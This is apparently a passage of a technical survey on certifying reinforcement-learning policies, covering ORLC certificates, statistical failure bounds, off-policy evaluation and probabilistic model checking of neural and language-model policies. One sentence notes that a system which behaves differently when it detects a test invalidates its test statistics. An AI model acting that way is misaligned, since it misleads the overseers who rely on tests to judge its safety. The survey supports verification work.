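The target of the pessimistic value is r + PV^π, where V^π is the value of the learner's policy. The learner computed that policy from the same observations that produced P̂. If some state appeared too often in the data by chance, the policy may rely on reaching it, and the estimate of the policy's value uses the same skewed observations. Researchers face the same problem when they test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it.

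An older approach bounds the error of P̂ for all possible value functions at once, so the bound holds however the policy depended on the data. This increases the width by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. With 100 states, the width is ten times larger, and getting back to the original width takes a hundred times as many visits.

Dann and colleagues split the error into two parts:

*(P̂ − P)V^π = (P̂ − P)V\* − (P̂ − P)(V\* − V^π).*

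The first part contains only the fixed function V\*, so the standard inequalities apply. The second part depends on the data, but V\* − V^π lies between 0 and U − L, and the backward calculation has already produced U − L for the next step. As learning proceeds, the second part becomes a product of two small quantities and shrinks faster than the first. The width is roughly Hφ(n) + SH²φ(n)², where φ(n) shrinks about as fast as 1/√n, and the leading term no longer contains √S. This method requires a policy from an efficient learner, because V\* − V^π might never become small for an arbitrary policy fitted to the data.

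The pessimistic values also improve learning. The optimistic bonus depends on how much V\* varies across the next states. Earlier algorithms relied on an indirect argument about regret to bound the error in estimating this variation, whereas ORLC bounds it directly using U − L. The number of episodes with a certificate above ε is then of order SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. For small ε the first term dominates, and it is the optimal PAC rate from the previous section. On random MDPs with 20 states and 4 actions, ORLC approached the optimal policy faster than two earlier optimistic algorithms, UBEV and UCBVI-BF. Its lead was larger with episodes of 50 steps than with 10, although the published curves show single runs.

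### How wide the certificates are

The rate hides constants, but a certificate is a number that the algorithm computes, so its width is easy to check. The published formula is

*ψ = (1 + √12 σ)φ(n) + 45SH²φ(n)² + P̂(U − L)/H,*

where σ is the standard deviation of U over the next states and

*φ(n)² = (0.52/n) × (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ)),*

with φ(n) never larger than 1.

With 10 states, 40 actions, 5 steps and δ = 0.1, the second logarithm is about 14.3 and 45SH² is 11,250. After 20,000 visits to one state–action pair, φ(n)² is about 0.000456, so the middle term of ψ is about 5.13, which is more than the maximum possible return of 5. The term drops below 5 only after about 20,500 visits, and until then the interval for that pair is trivial. At five visits per episode, it would take about 1.64 million episodes to visit all 400 pairs that often. The interval stays trivial even longer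 at the last step, where the remaining return is at most 1, because the middle term is the same at every step and stays above 1 until about 104,000 visits.

The paper's appendix gives a tighter version that uses separate widths for the optimistic and pessimistic values and takes the smallest of several valid formulas for each. With the same numbers, the pessimistic width at the first step falls below 5 after about 240 visits. At the last step both widths are φ(n), which is about 0.1 after 880 visits. Dann and colleagues call the main-text widths "slightly loose", which is an understatement if they require 85 times as many visits. The appendix version is the better choice for implementing ORLC, and Dann and colleagues used it in their comparison with UBEV and UCBVI-BF.

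The regret bound is of order √(SAH²K) + S²AH³. As with UBEV, the first term exceeds the second only in very long runs (for this problem, after 25 million episodes).

### Contexts, and what the simulation tested

In many applications, episodes differ in ways that are known before they begin, such as the age or illness of the patient being treated. A second algorithm, ORLC-SI (SI stands for "side information"), receives a description of these differences, called the context, as a list of numbers before each episode. It assumes that the average rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of the context, with unknown coefficients that stay the same in all episodes. The contexts can arrive in any order, and an adversary may even choose them.

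ORLC-SI estimates the coefficients by least squares and then computes optimistic and pessimistic values as before. Its confidence intervals are wider when the new context is unlike earlier ones, so an unusual patient gets a wide certificate even after many ordinary patients.

Dann and colleagues prove a cumulative IPOC bound for ORLC-SI and show that the mistake version does not hold for it. Their counterexample has two actions and two alternating contexts, and a different action is better in each context. Every time the algorithm plays an action in the context where it is better, that action's confidence interval in the other context widens slightly, because the width grows with a logarithm of the total amount of data. Eventually the worse action in that context looks promising again and the algorithm returns to it, so wide certificates recur forever.

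The main simulation has 10 states, 40 actions and episodes of 5 steps. The context is a list of ten numbers that affects only the rewards. For the first 2 million episodes, four of the ten numbers are nearly always close to zero. After that, all ten are equally likely to be large, as when a regional outage fills a call centre with a type of call that used to be rare. Both the true optimality gap and the certificates jump at the change. The algorithm never observes the gap, but the correlation between the gap and the certificates over the 4 million episodes is 0.94.

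That is a good result for a change in the distribution of contexts. The rewards remained linear in the context, with the same coefficients, and the transition probabilities never changed, so the assumptions behind the certificates still held after the 2 millionth episode. If the coefficients had changed instead, the algorithm would have kept counting the old data as evidence, its confidence intervals would have stayed narrow, and the certificates could have missed the drop in performance entirely.

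A high correlation also doesn't mean that the certificates are close to the gaps. In a second experiment, with one-step episodes, the correlation was 0.88, but when the certificate exceeded 0.2, the true gap exceeded 0.2 in only a little over 42% of cases. If a supervisor had intervened at that threshold, more than half of the interventions would have been false alarms. That rate may be acceptable to a doctor but perhaps not to a call centre.

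A third experiment tests ORLC on a choice among 100 actions with no context. The algorithm still tries poor actions from time to time, and its certificates widen in those episodes. A simpler warning based on how unfamiliar the context is would miss these drops in performance, because this task has no context.

In the main simulation, the certificates were useful even though the theorem's bound on their sum was too loose to be informative. The bound is of order 55,000√K after K episodes, if we ignore logarithms and set the remaining constants to 1. Trivial certificates of 5 would add up to 5K, which is less than the bound until about 121 million episodes, and the simulation ran for only 4 million. The theorem's second condition concerns how fast certificates must shrink in the worst case, and a user who can see the actual certificates doesn't need that rate.

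### Later work

Some successors keep the finite model and improve the rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that receive extra observations at each step. One example is a robot arm that sorts objects into bins. An object's shape matters only near the hand, so elsewhere one observation can count for every shape. In the leading term of the cumulative IPOC bound, the number of state–action pairs, SA, is replaced by M, the size of the largest set of pairs whose links contain no cycle. If the pairs fall into groups where each observation counts for the whole group, M is the number of groups. The extra observations must be correct samples of what would have happened. If a designer wrongly believes that two situations behave alike, the certificates will be narrow and possibly false.

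*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this analysis to several reward functions. For each reward function, the main proof bounds the accumulated difference between an optimistic and a conservative evaluation, again with finitely many states and actions.

An ORLC certificate concerns the expected return, so a policy with an excellent certificate can still go badly for one patient. Dann and colleagues named certificates for risk as future work. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) certifies chance constraints, which limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget. From samples, it builds a set of plausible transition probabilities, computes the worst case over that set for each candidate policy, and picks the policy with the best estimated return among those that pass. The method assumes known, bounded rewards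 and costs, and a generative model, which is a simulator that returns as many next states as the learner wants for any state and action. It certifies policies to choose one before deployment, not over a sequence of episodes in the real environment.

Guarantees are harder to obtain beyond tabular MDPs. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a Uniform-PAC bound under the linear MDP assumption, but such a bound does not provide certificates for individual episodes.

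For neural networks without a model of the environment, the closest successor is probably PB-SAC, introduced in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025). It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard method for training policies with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. PB-SAC maintains a probability distribution ρ over the policy network's weights and periodically recomputes a performance bound during training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected return of policies drawn from ρ is at least an estimate from recorded runs minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between ρ and a reference distribution, which in the basic version is fixed before any data are seen.

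The theorem holds for all distributions ρ simultaneously, so it still applies when training has chosen ρ using the same data. PB-SAC accounts for this dependence on the data with the distance penalty, whereas ORLC handles it by using the fact that its policy approaches the best one.

The bound assumes that the environment has a finite mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the state no longer depends noticeably on where the run began. A robot that stays at the goal once it arrives, and stays down once it falls, has no finite mixing time by this definition. Because the recorded runs come from another policy, the estimate weights each run's return by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce that run. The bound also assumes that these weighted returns stay within a known range, which PB-SAC can ensure by cutting off very large weights. If rewards are non-negative,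 this only lowers the estimate, so the bound remains valid but becomes more conservative. Zitouni and colleagues report informative values on several continuous-control tasks.

The PB-SAC theorem covers one set of recorded runs, whereas an IPOC bound covers every certificate in an unlimited sequence. Someone who monitors the PB-SAC bound throughout training would have to divide δ among the times they check it. Bounds that allow continuous monitoring exist for a policy that has already been trained. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked a certified lower bound at each of 2,000 steps, and the bound held at every step in 218 of 220 runs.

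PB-SAC bounds only the return, not the optimality gap, which is harder to bound for any algorithm. Data on a policy is enough to bound its return from below, but a bound on the gap also requires an upper limit on the return of every untried policy. In a finite model, ORLC gets this limit from its counts by assigning the highest possible value to untried actions. ORLC-SI uses its linear assumption to apply information from one context to another. For a neural network policy that steers by camera, most situations are new, and without some assumption about how they resemble earlier ones, the only safe upper limit is the maximum possible return.

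## Statistical bounds on a policy that has stopped learning

A certificate issued during learning must account for a policy that changes after every episode. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the problem is much simpler because the policy has a single failure probability in a given environment. Anyone who can run the policy enough times can bound that probability. The calculation uses only the number of runs and failures, so it is the same for a two-entry table and a network with billions of weights.

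### Counting clean runs

Let p be the probability that a run fails, under a definition of failure that the testers fix in advance. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that p is small. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to δ and solving for p gives the bound. With confidence 1 − δ,

*p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N), which is about ln(1/δ)/N.*

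For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3. So 3,000 failure-free runs give a bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million such runs. At a minute per run, a single robot needs 50 hours to reach the first bound and nearly six years to reach the second. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, by comparison, takes only 2.3 times as many runs for the same bound.

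If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound, which is the largest p at which that many failures or fewer would still have probability at least δ. Three failures in 3,000 runs give a bound of about 0.26%.

Statistical model checking applies such bounds to random simulations of an executable model. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many tools use unsound statistics, meaning that their intervals miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. One example is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which has zero width after 3,000 clean runs, as if failure were impossible. Other tools are sound but need more runs than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure probability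 after 3,000 clean runs and needs 1.5 million to reach 0.1%.

The stopping rule also matters. If a team restarts its count after each failure and stops at 3,000 successful runs in a row, a policy that fails once in 500 runs will pass after about 200,000 runs on average.

Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when runs are scored by return instead of by failure. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, the expected return is at least the average of 3,000 runs minus 22, with 95% confidence. Other inequalities use the spread of the observed returns and are often tighter, but they also need a known range. Without a known range, any finite sample could miss a rare and enormous loss.

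### Independent runs from the right distribution

Runs are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Suppose the corridor robot completes 100 clean runs on each of 30 floors. If safety depends on how slippery the floor is, the 100 runs on one floor mostly repeat the same evidence. The team has 3,000 clean runs but only 30 independent floors, so it can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that the robot is unsafe on 9.5% of all floors.

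"Same distribution" means that the starting positions, disturbances, sensor noise and human behaviour in the tests are drawn at random from those the policy will meet in use. Test runs must also last as long as runs in use, because a 1,000-step test cannot show whether the system would fall at step 1,001. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test violates the condition even if every scenario is realistic.

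Even when the condition holds, the bound applies only to an average. A policy that fails in 1% of runs from random starting positions may fail every time in one corner of the room. If the robot's charging station is in that corner, the 1% average is a poor guide to how often the robot will fail.

### Tasks the policy has never met

With many floors and many runs on each, uncertainty comes from both which floors the team happened to test and what happened in the runs on each floor. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that accounts for both. Each task is a whole MDP, so tasks can differ in dynamics, rewards and goals.

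The user picks a performance threshold B, such as a 90% success rate. The tester draws n tasks at random, runs the fixed policy m times in each, and computes a lower bound on its expected performance in each task. Each of these bounds has confidence 1 − β. From the number of tasks whose lower bound reaches B, the theorem derives a statement of this form:

*With confidence 1 − δ, the policy's expected performance is at least B in a fraction 1 − ε of all tasks.*

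The main grid-world experiment uses 200 tasks, 1,000 runs per task, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. If the policy succeeds in all 1,000 runs of a task, its certified success rate on that task is at least 99.1%. If all 200 tasks reach B, the theorem's formula gives ε ≈ 0.07, so the policy meets the threshold in at least 93% of tasks.

If the threshold B is fixed in advance, an elementary argument gives a tighter bound. A task in which the policy's true performance is below B passes with probability at most β, so the probability that a random task passes is at most β above the true fraction of good tasks. The 200 tasks are independent, so the zero-failure bound applies and gives a pass probability of at least 97.7%. Subtracting β gives a lower bound on the fraction of good tasks, which is only slightly smaller. The theorem is looser because it must also hold when the number of per-task bounds that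 have to be correct is chosen after seeing the data.

Schnitzer and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots with varying mass and size, and a navigation policy that receives its instructions as logical formulas. Their tests ranged from 50 tasks with 100 runs each to 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. In every environment, the certified curve stayed below a reference curve estimated from 10 million runs, and it was closest to that reference where the policy was most reliable.

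The guarantee suits a robot that will work in one new warehouse for months. If B is 95%, the robot can meet the threshold and still fail one run in 20. A guarantee about the next run in a new warehouse requires a different bound, to which each tested warehouse contributes only one independent run. Both bounds assume that the new warehouse comes from the same distribution as the tested ones.

### Choosing a policy by its test results

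The zero-failure bound assumes that the test results did not influence which policy the team chose. Suppose a team replays the same 3,000 scenarios with twenty candidate policies and keeps one with a clean record. If each candidate fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of a clean record. If the candidates also fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team would then claim 95% confidence in a false bound of 0.1%.

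One remedy is to test the chosen policy on 3,000 new scenarios. Another is to divide δ by the number of candidates, which raises the requirement from 3,000 clean runs to about 6,000. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would raise it to only about 17,000.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds testing into the search for a policy. The algorithm trains a network on a finite set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It uses an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the weights, runs the altered policies and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. It then tests the trained policy on new random scenarios. If a scenario leads to a safety violation or too low a return, the algorithm adds it to the training set and starts another round. If the policy passes,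 the algorithm certifies with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation or to a return below a stated level.

On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, the certified return of 12,240 is higher than the best average the paper lists for a standard method, 11,888, although SMC-ES is well behind the leaders on the four-legged Ant. The search took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors. The paper overstates the result when it says its policy guarantees that the body "never falls regardless of its initial state", because the certificate allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios.

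The same test, restricted to safety, rejected 19 of 25 ready-made policies from a public collection. A single fall is enough for rejection, so a policy that falls on average once in 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of being rejected in a test of 1,000 runs. The rejections therefore don't show that each of the 19 policies fails more than 1% of the time.

SMC-ES avoids reusing test scenarios, but it may test many candidates before one passes, and its correctness proof applies the guarantee for a single test to whichever test succeeds. If ten candidates in a row each failed slightly more than 1% of the time, the chance of a false certificate could approach 10% instead of 1%. The published certificates have enough margin to absorb this. By the zero-failure formula, 459 runs without a failure are enough to certify a failure probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence, and the paper reports well over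 1,000 per successful test. A policy with a failure probability above 1% has at most about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 runs, so the total risk would stay below 1% even after 200 tests.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies the same procedure to very small networks and obtains a guarantee of the same form, as expected, since the bound does not depend on network size.

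Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, applied the method to physical robots. Their version begins with a small region of starting states and enlarges it each time a policy passes the test. The final region was 6 times larger than a mathematically certified one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times larger for a small drone. The final policies worked on the hardware, even in the wind of a powerful fan.

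The policies from the first stage had passed the same kind of test on the smaller region, but they transferred badly. One of the two cart policies failed to stabilise the pole, and neither drone policy could complete its course in a more detailed simulator. These failures don't contradict the certificates, which covered a different simulator and a different set of starting states. The size of the certified region may be a useful sign of readiness, as the paper proposes, but the evidence comes from two machines, and no theorem connects that size to performance on hardware.

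### PAC-Bayes bounds

Dividing δ among candidates works for twenty policies or a million, but training a neural network selects from a practically unlimited set of weights. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to this case. The shares of δ don't have to be equal, as long as the tester fixes them before seeing the data. A candidate with share P(π) then adds ln(1/P(π)) to the numerator of the bound. For continuous weights, the shares become a probability distribution P over all possible networks, and training returns another distribution, ρ. The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖P), which is zero if ρ equals P and grows as training concentrates ρ on networks improbable under P.

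Let f̂ be the average failure rate on n recorded scenarios when the weights are drawn from ρ, and let f be the true rate. In a standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

*kl(f̂‖f) ≤ (KL(ρ‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,*

where kl is the same divergence applied to two coins with failure rates f̂ and f. With 3,000 scenarios, no failures and δ = 0.05, a distribution that has not moved from P gets a bound of 0.26%. If training has moved it by a divergence of 300, the bound is about 10%. A separate test with 3,000 clean runs would give 0.1%.

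Unlike with a separate test, the owner can use the same scenarios for training and certification. But the bound covers the average over networks drawn from ρ, not one particular network. A single network has infinite divergence from a continuous P, so the owner has to draw new weights from ρ for each run or find an additional argument that covers the chosen network.

Policies bring another difficulty, because runs recorded with one network don't directly show how another would have done. One solution is to replay the same starting states and disturbances in a simulator for each set of weights. The PB-SAC algorithm by Zitouni and colleagues reweights recorded runs instead. If another 3,000 runs are easy to collect, a separate test is simpler and usually gives a much tighter bound. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when every run takes time on a physical machine and the team can't set any aside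 for testing.

### Using data from another policy

Sometimes people want a bound on a new policy's performance before running it at all. A hospital, for example, may have records of treatments under its current policy and want to know how a new one would do. Earlier methods could estimate this, but they gave no confidence bounds for problems with several steps. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) supplied those bounds.

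The bounds start from importance weighting. The weight of a recorded run is the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the calculation doesn't require them. If the old policy chose between slow and fast with equal probability, a robot run with a slow step in the first cell and a fast step in the second has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4 for the slow-then-fast policy. Any run with a slow step in the second cell has a weight of zero. The average of return times weight is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return.

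Long runs are a problem because the variance of the weights grows with the number of steps. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. Only about one run in a million (2²⁰) matches the new policy, and its weight is 2²⁰. A set of 100,000 recorded runs has a 91% chance of containing no match. Policies that differ less still cause problems over longer runs. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time, the variance of the weights is about 1.2 after 20 steps but about 50 after 100.

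Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps in a version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, where true expected returns lie between 0 and 1. The largest weighted return observed was about 316, and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000.

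Their solution is to cut off every weighted return at a threshold. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average also holds for the original. The threshold has to be independent of the data used to compute the bound, so they choose it on a twentieth of the runs and compute the bound on the rest. The resulting lower bound was 0.154.

They also tried the method on online advertising, in a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. Two million runs of the old policy were enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the new one averaged at least 0.077. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a robotics laboratory cannot, which is why *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the method as unusable in robotics. The paper discusses bootstrapping,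 which resamples the recorded runs and needs fewer of them but gives only approximate confidence.

Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends an estimator that combines weighting with a learned model. The extension often reduces mean squared error by orders of magnitude, but a more accurate estimate is not a confidence bound. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an algorithm for choosing a policy. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below that minimum with probability at most δ.

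All these methods depend on coverage, which means that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old robot always went slow in the second cell, the records contain nothing about going fast there, and the weighted estimate for the slow-then-fast policy is zero, although its true return is 0.938. Thomas and colleagues show that the lower bound remains valid, because the missing runs count as if they had earned the worst possible return. But the bound is useless here, and an upper bound computed the same way would be false.

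Poor coverage can also be a matter of degree. Steier describes the concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly the data cover the states that the new policy visits. The larger it is, the more data a guarantee requires, and if it is infinite, no amount of data can ensure an improvement without further assumptions. Weighting also requires a record of the old policy's action probabilities. An advertising system can log them automatically, but a doctor choosing a treatment probably doesn't write down how likely they were to choose each alternative.

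## Model checking a learned policy in a finite model

An algorithm can compute a policy's probability of failure directly from a finite model of its environment. This avoids the sampling error of estimating the probability from runs of the policy, which is the only option without a model. The computation is a form of model checking, which means deciding by algorithm whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a specification. For the corridor robot, the model is the table of probabilities for slow and fast steps, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

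### The Markov chain a policy induces

The Markov chain that results from fixing a policy in an MDP is called the induced Markov chain. It keeps only the probabilities listed for the action that the policy takes in each state. For the robot that goes slow in the first cell and fast in the second, the chain is:

| From | To first cell | To second cell | To goal | To fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.01 |
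| Second cell | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fallen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the policy chooses actions at random, each entry is an average over the actions, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each one. A robot that went slow 70% of the time in the first cell would advance with probability 0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.838 at each attempt, stay put with probability 0.14 and fall with probability 0.022.

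### Stating requirements on runs

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a run unfolds. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, puts a limit on the probability of the runs that fit a description. Its two most common descriptions are "eventually φ", which holds if some state of the run satisfies φ, and "φ until ψ", which holds if the run reaches a ψ-state and every state before it satisfies φ. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example

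*P≥0.99(¬collision U goal),*

which requires the robot to reach its goal without a collision on the way, with probability at least 0.99. A reward function can penalise collisions, but this only trades them off against progress and does not enforce a limit on their probability.

Suppose the corridor robot's owner requires P≥0.95(eventually goal). A fallen robot never gets up, so this probability already counts only runs that reach the goal without a fall on the way.

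### Solving for the probabilities

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of eventually reaching the goal from the first and second cell. Each equals the average of the values one step later:

*x₁ = 0.20x₁ + 0.79x₂,*

*x₂ = 0.95.*

Moving 0.20x₁ to the left gives x₁ = (0.79/0.80)x₂. The factor 0.79/0.80 = 0.9875 is the probability that going slow eventually gets the robot out of a cell. The learned policy therefore arrives with probability 0.9875 × 0.95 = 0.938, which is below the required 0.95.

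To find the best possible policy, a model checker takes the maximum over the actions in each equation. The maximum is 0.9875² = 0.975, from going slow in both cells, so the learned policy's optimality gap is 0.037. The minimum is 0.9025, from going fast in both cells. Model checkers label these values P_max and P_min. Gross notes that, for "eventually" and "until" properties without a time limit, a policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises can attain each value.

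Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm solve the same kind of equations with one unknown per state. They first search the chain for states that cannot reach the goal and set the values of those states to zero. Without this step, the equation for the fallen state would be x = x, which any number satisfies.

A common method for large chains is to start with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly substitute the values into the equations. For the learned policy, x₁ is 0.751 after two rounds, 0.901 after three and 0.931 after four, and it approaches 0.938. Because the substitution has to stop after a finite number of rounds, the answer can contain a small numerical error.

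The value after k rounds is also the probability of arriving within k steps, which PCTL can express as a time-limited "eventually". With a limit of three steps, the learned policy arrives with probability 0.901 and the robot that always goes slow with probability 0.874, so the ranking of the two policies reverses. The best plan for three steps reaches 0.955 by going slow while there is time to spare and fast otherwise. This plan depends on the number of steps left, so the state has to include a counter.

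### Querying a neural policy state by state

None of this requires looking inside the policy, only running it to get actions. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, starts in the initial state and runs the network once to get an action. It adds the possible next states to the chain and repeats this for each new state. A larger network makes each run slower but doesn't by itself add runs. By contrast, bounding a network's outputs over a region of inputs requires reasoning about its individual neurons.

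*COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a policy that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The policy's network has four layers of 512 neurons. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, but the policy reaches only 27,856 states. The check took 51 seconds and found a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails, although some policy within the same budget avoids failure altogether.

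Another paper called *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The policy reaches about 5,200 of 1.7 million states and runs out of stock within 100 simulated days with probability 2.9%. An "until" query gives a probability of 1.5% that stock goes from five or more units straight to zero, so roughly half of all stockouts happen without a period of low stock in which staff could step in. The lowest stockout probability for any policy is about 3 in 10 billion, though a policy that only avoids stockouts might waste more platelets.

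In both cases the full model was small enough to solve, so the owner could have computed an optimal policy instead of using the learned one. Checking only the reachable part is more useful when the full model is too large to build.

A policy can also achieve a perfect score in a model and still be untrustworthy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) reports a learned policy with a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The worst policy achieves 0.633. In 93.4% of states, the input that most influenced the learned policy was the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours, so the policy may be continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That works in the model, but it may not work for real patients, because the records date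 from 2001 to 2012 and the model sorts all patients into 716 conditions.

In Gross's paper on weight-space programming, a language model writes the weights of a small network directly and uses Storm's results to decide whether to revise them. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, which covered three environments, the first network already achieved the optimal probability. A separate experiment, in which a vehicle had to keep a reserve of fuel, showed that high accuracy on single decisions is no substitute for checking the closed loop. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match a dataset of optimal actions. This raised agreement with the dataset to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met the fuel requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, it met the requirement again.

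### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce policies that choose at random. Earlier versions of COOL-MC handled them by following only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with positive probability and take the weighted average described above. They compared the two methods on simplified versions of two video games, Freeway and Crazy Climber, and on Avoidance, a grid with two moving obstacles:

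| Query | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the far side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision risk of zero for a policy that is certain to collide. A likely reason is that the query has no time limit, and over an endless climb even a small chance of a bad move at each step makes a collision certain.

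The measurements support the claim that run time depends mainly on the size of the chain. The Crazy Climber network has 16 times as many neurons as the Avoidance network, yet the two checks took almost equally long. Nearly all of the time went into building the chain, and solving the equations took negligible time. By comparison, building and checking the full MDPs of these two environments, without any policy, took 0.4 and 2 seconds.

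In all three benchmarks, the random policy reached as many states as the full MDP contains. We should expect this if the network turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, as is usual, because softmax gives every action a positive probability. The policy can then reach any state that some sequence of actions can reach, so the state-by-state method loses its main saving.

### Language models as policies

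The method only needs the oracle to return an action for each state it queries, so the oracle can also be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a prompt and read an action from the reply. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The result therefore applies to the model together with its prompt, seed and the code that reads the reply.

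The tests used small open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. Most of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary learned policy. A model that reasons before it answers took more than four hours for 17 states in Frozen Lake, and on a stock-trading task it reached the five-hour limit without finishing.

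One model, Mistral 7B, never fell into a hole, but it also never reached the goal, because it reached only four states and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. An agent that stays in a safe corner satisfies the specification "never fall into a hole", so a requirement like "no fall until the goal" is usually better.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies the approach to text generation, using a Markov chain that follows the model's output one token at a time. The method drops improbable continuations to keep the chain finite and small, and a theorem bounds the resulting error.

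### Product automata

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier in the run. Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel at one end of a 100-cell corridor and then deliver it to the other. In cell 50, it may or may not have the parcel, so its cell alone does not determine what it still has to do.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such sequences, as well as requirements on endless runs, such as "visit both ends again and again". To check an LTL formula, the checker translates it into an automaton, which reads the run and tracks progress. The parcel task needs three automaton states: nothing done, parcel collected and parcel delivered. The checker then builds the product, in which each state pairs a cell with an automaton state. Here the product has 300 states, and the requirement becomes "eventually delivered".

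Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) prove in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that the product of the system and the automaton has the same probability of success as the original system. The automaton follows the run without influencing it, so the transition probabilities stay the same.

Checking a requirement on infinite runs takes one more step. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. The checker finds all such sets, marks those that satisfy the requirement, and solves linear equations for the probability of reaching a marked set.

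The automaton can make the model much larger. If the robot has ten parcels to collect in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each set of parcels already collected, which multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system. A policy with memory also enlarges the model. COOL-MC assumes that the action depends only on the current state, so the contents of the policy's memory would have to become part of the state.

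### State explosion

Even without an automaton, the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of objects in the environment. Avoidance has 15,625 (25³) states, one for each way to place an agent and two obstacles on 25 cells. A third obstacle would raise this to about 390,000. If the time per state stayed the same, building the chain would take about nine hours instead of 22 minutes, and more than nine days with a fourth obstacle. The true times would probably be longer, because each state would also have more possible successors.

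Checking takes more computation when the transition probabilities are uncertain. An interval MDP gives a range for each probability, and the checker uses the worst values within the ranges. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, a state with 21 possible successors has about 3.9 million extreme combinations of probabilities. Their algorithms avoid listing them all by solving a sequence of small linear programs.

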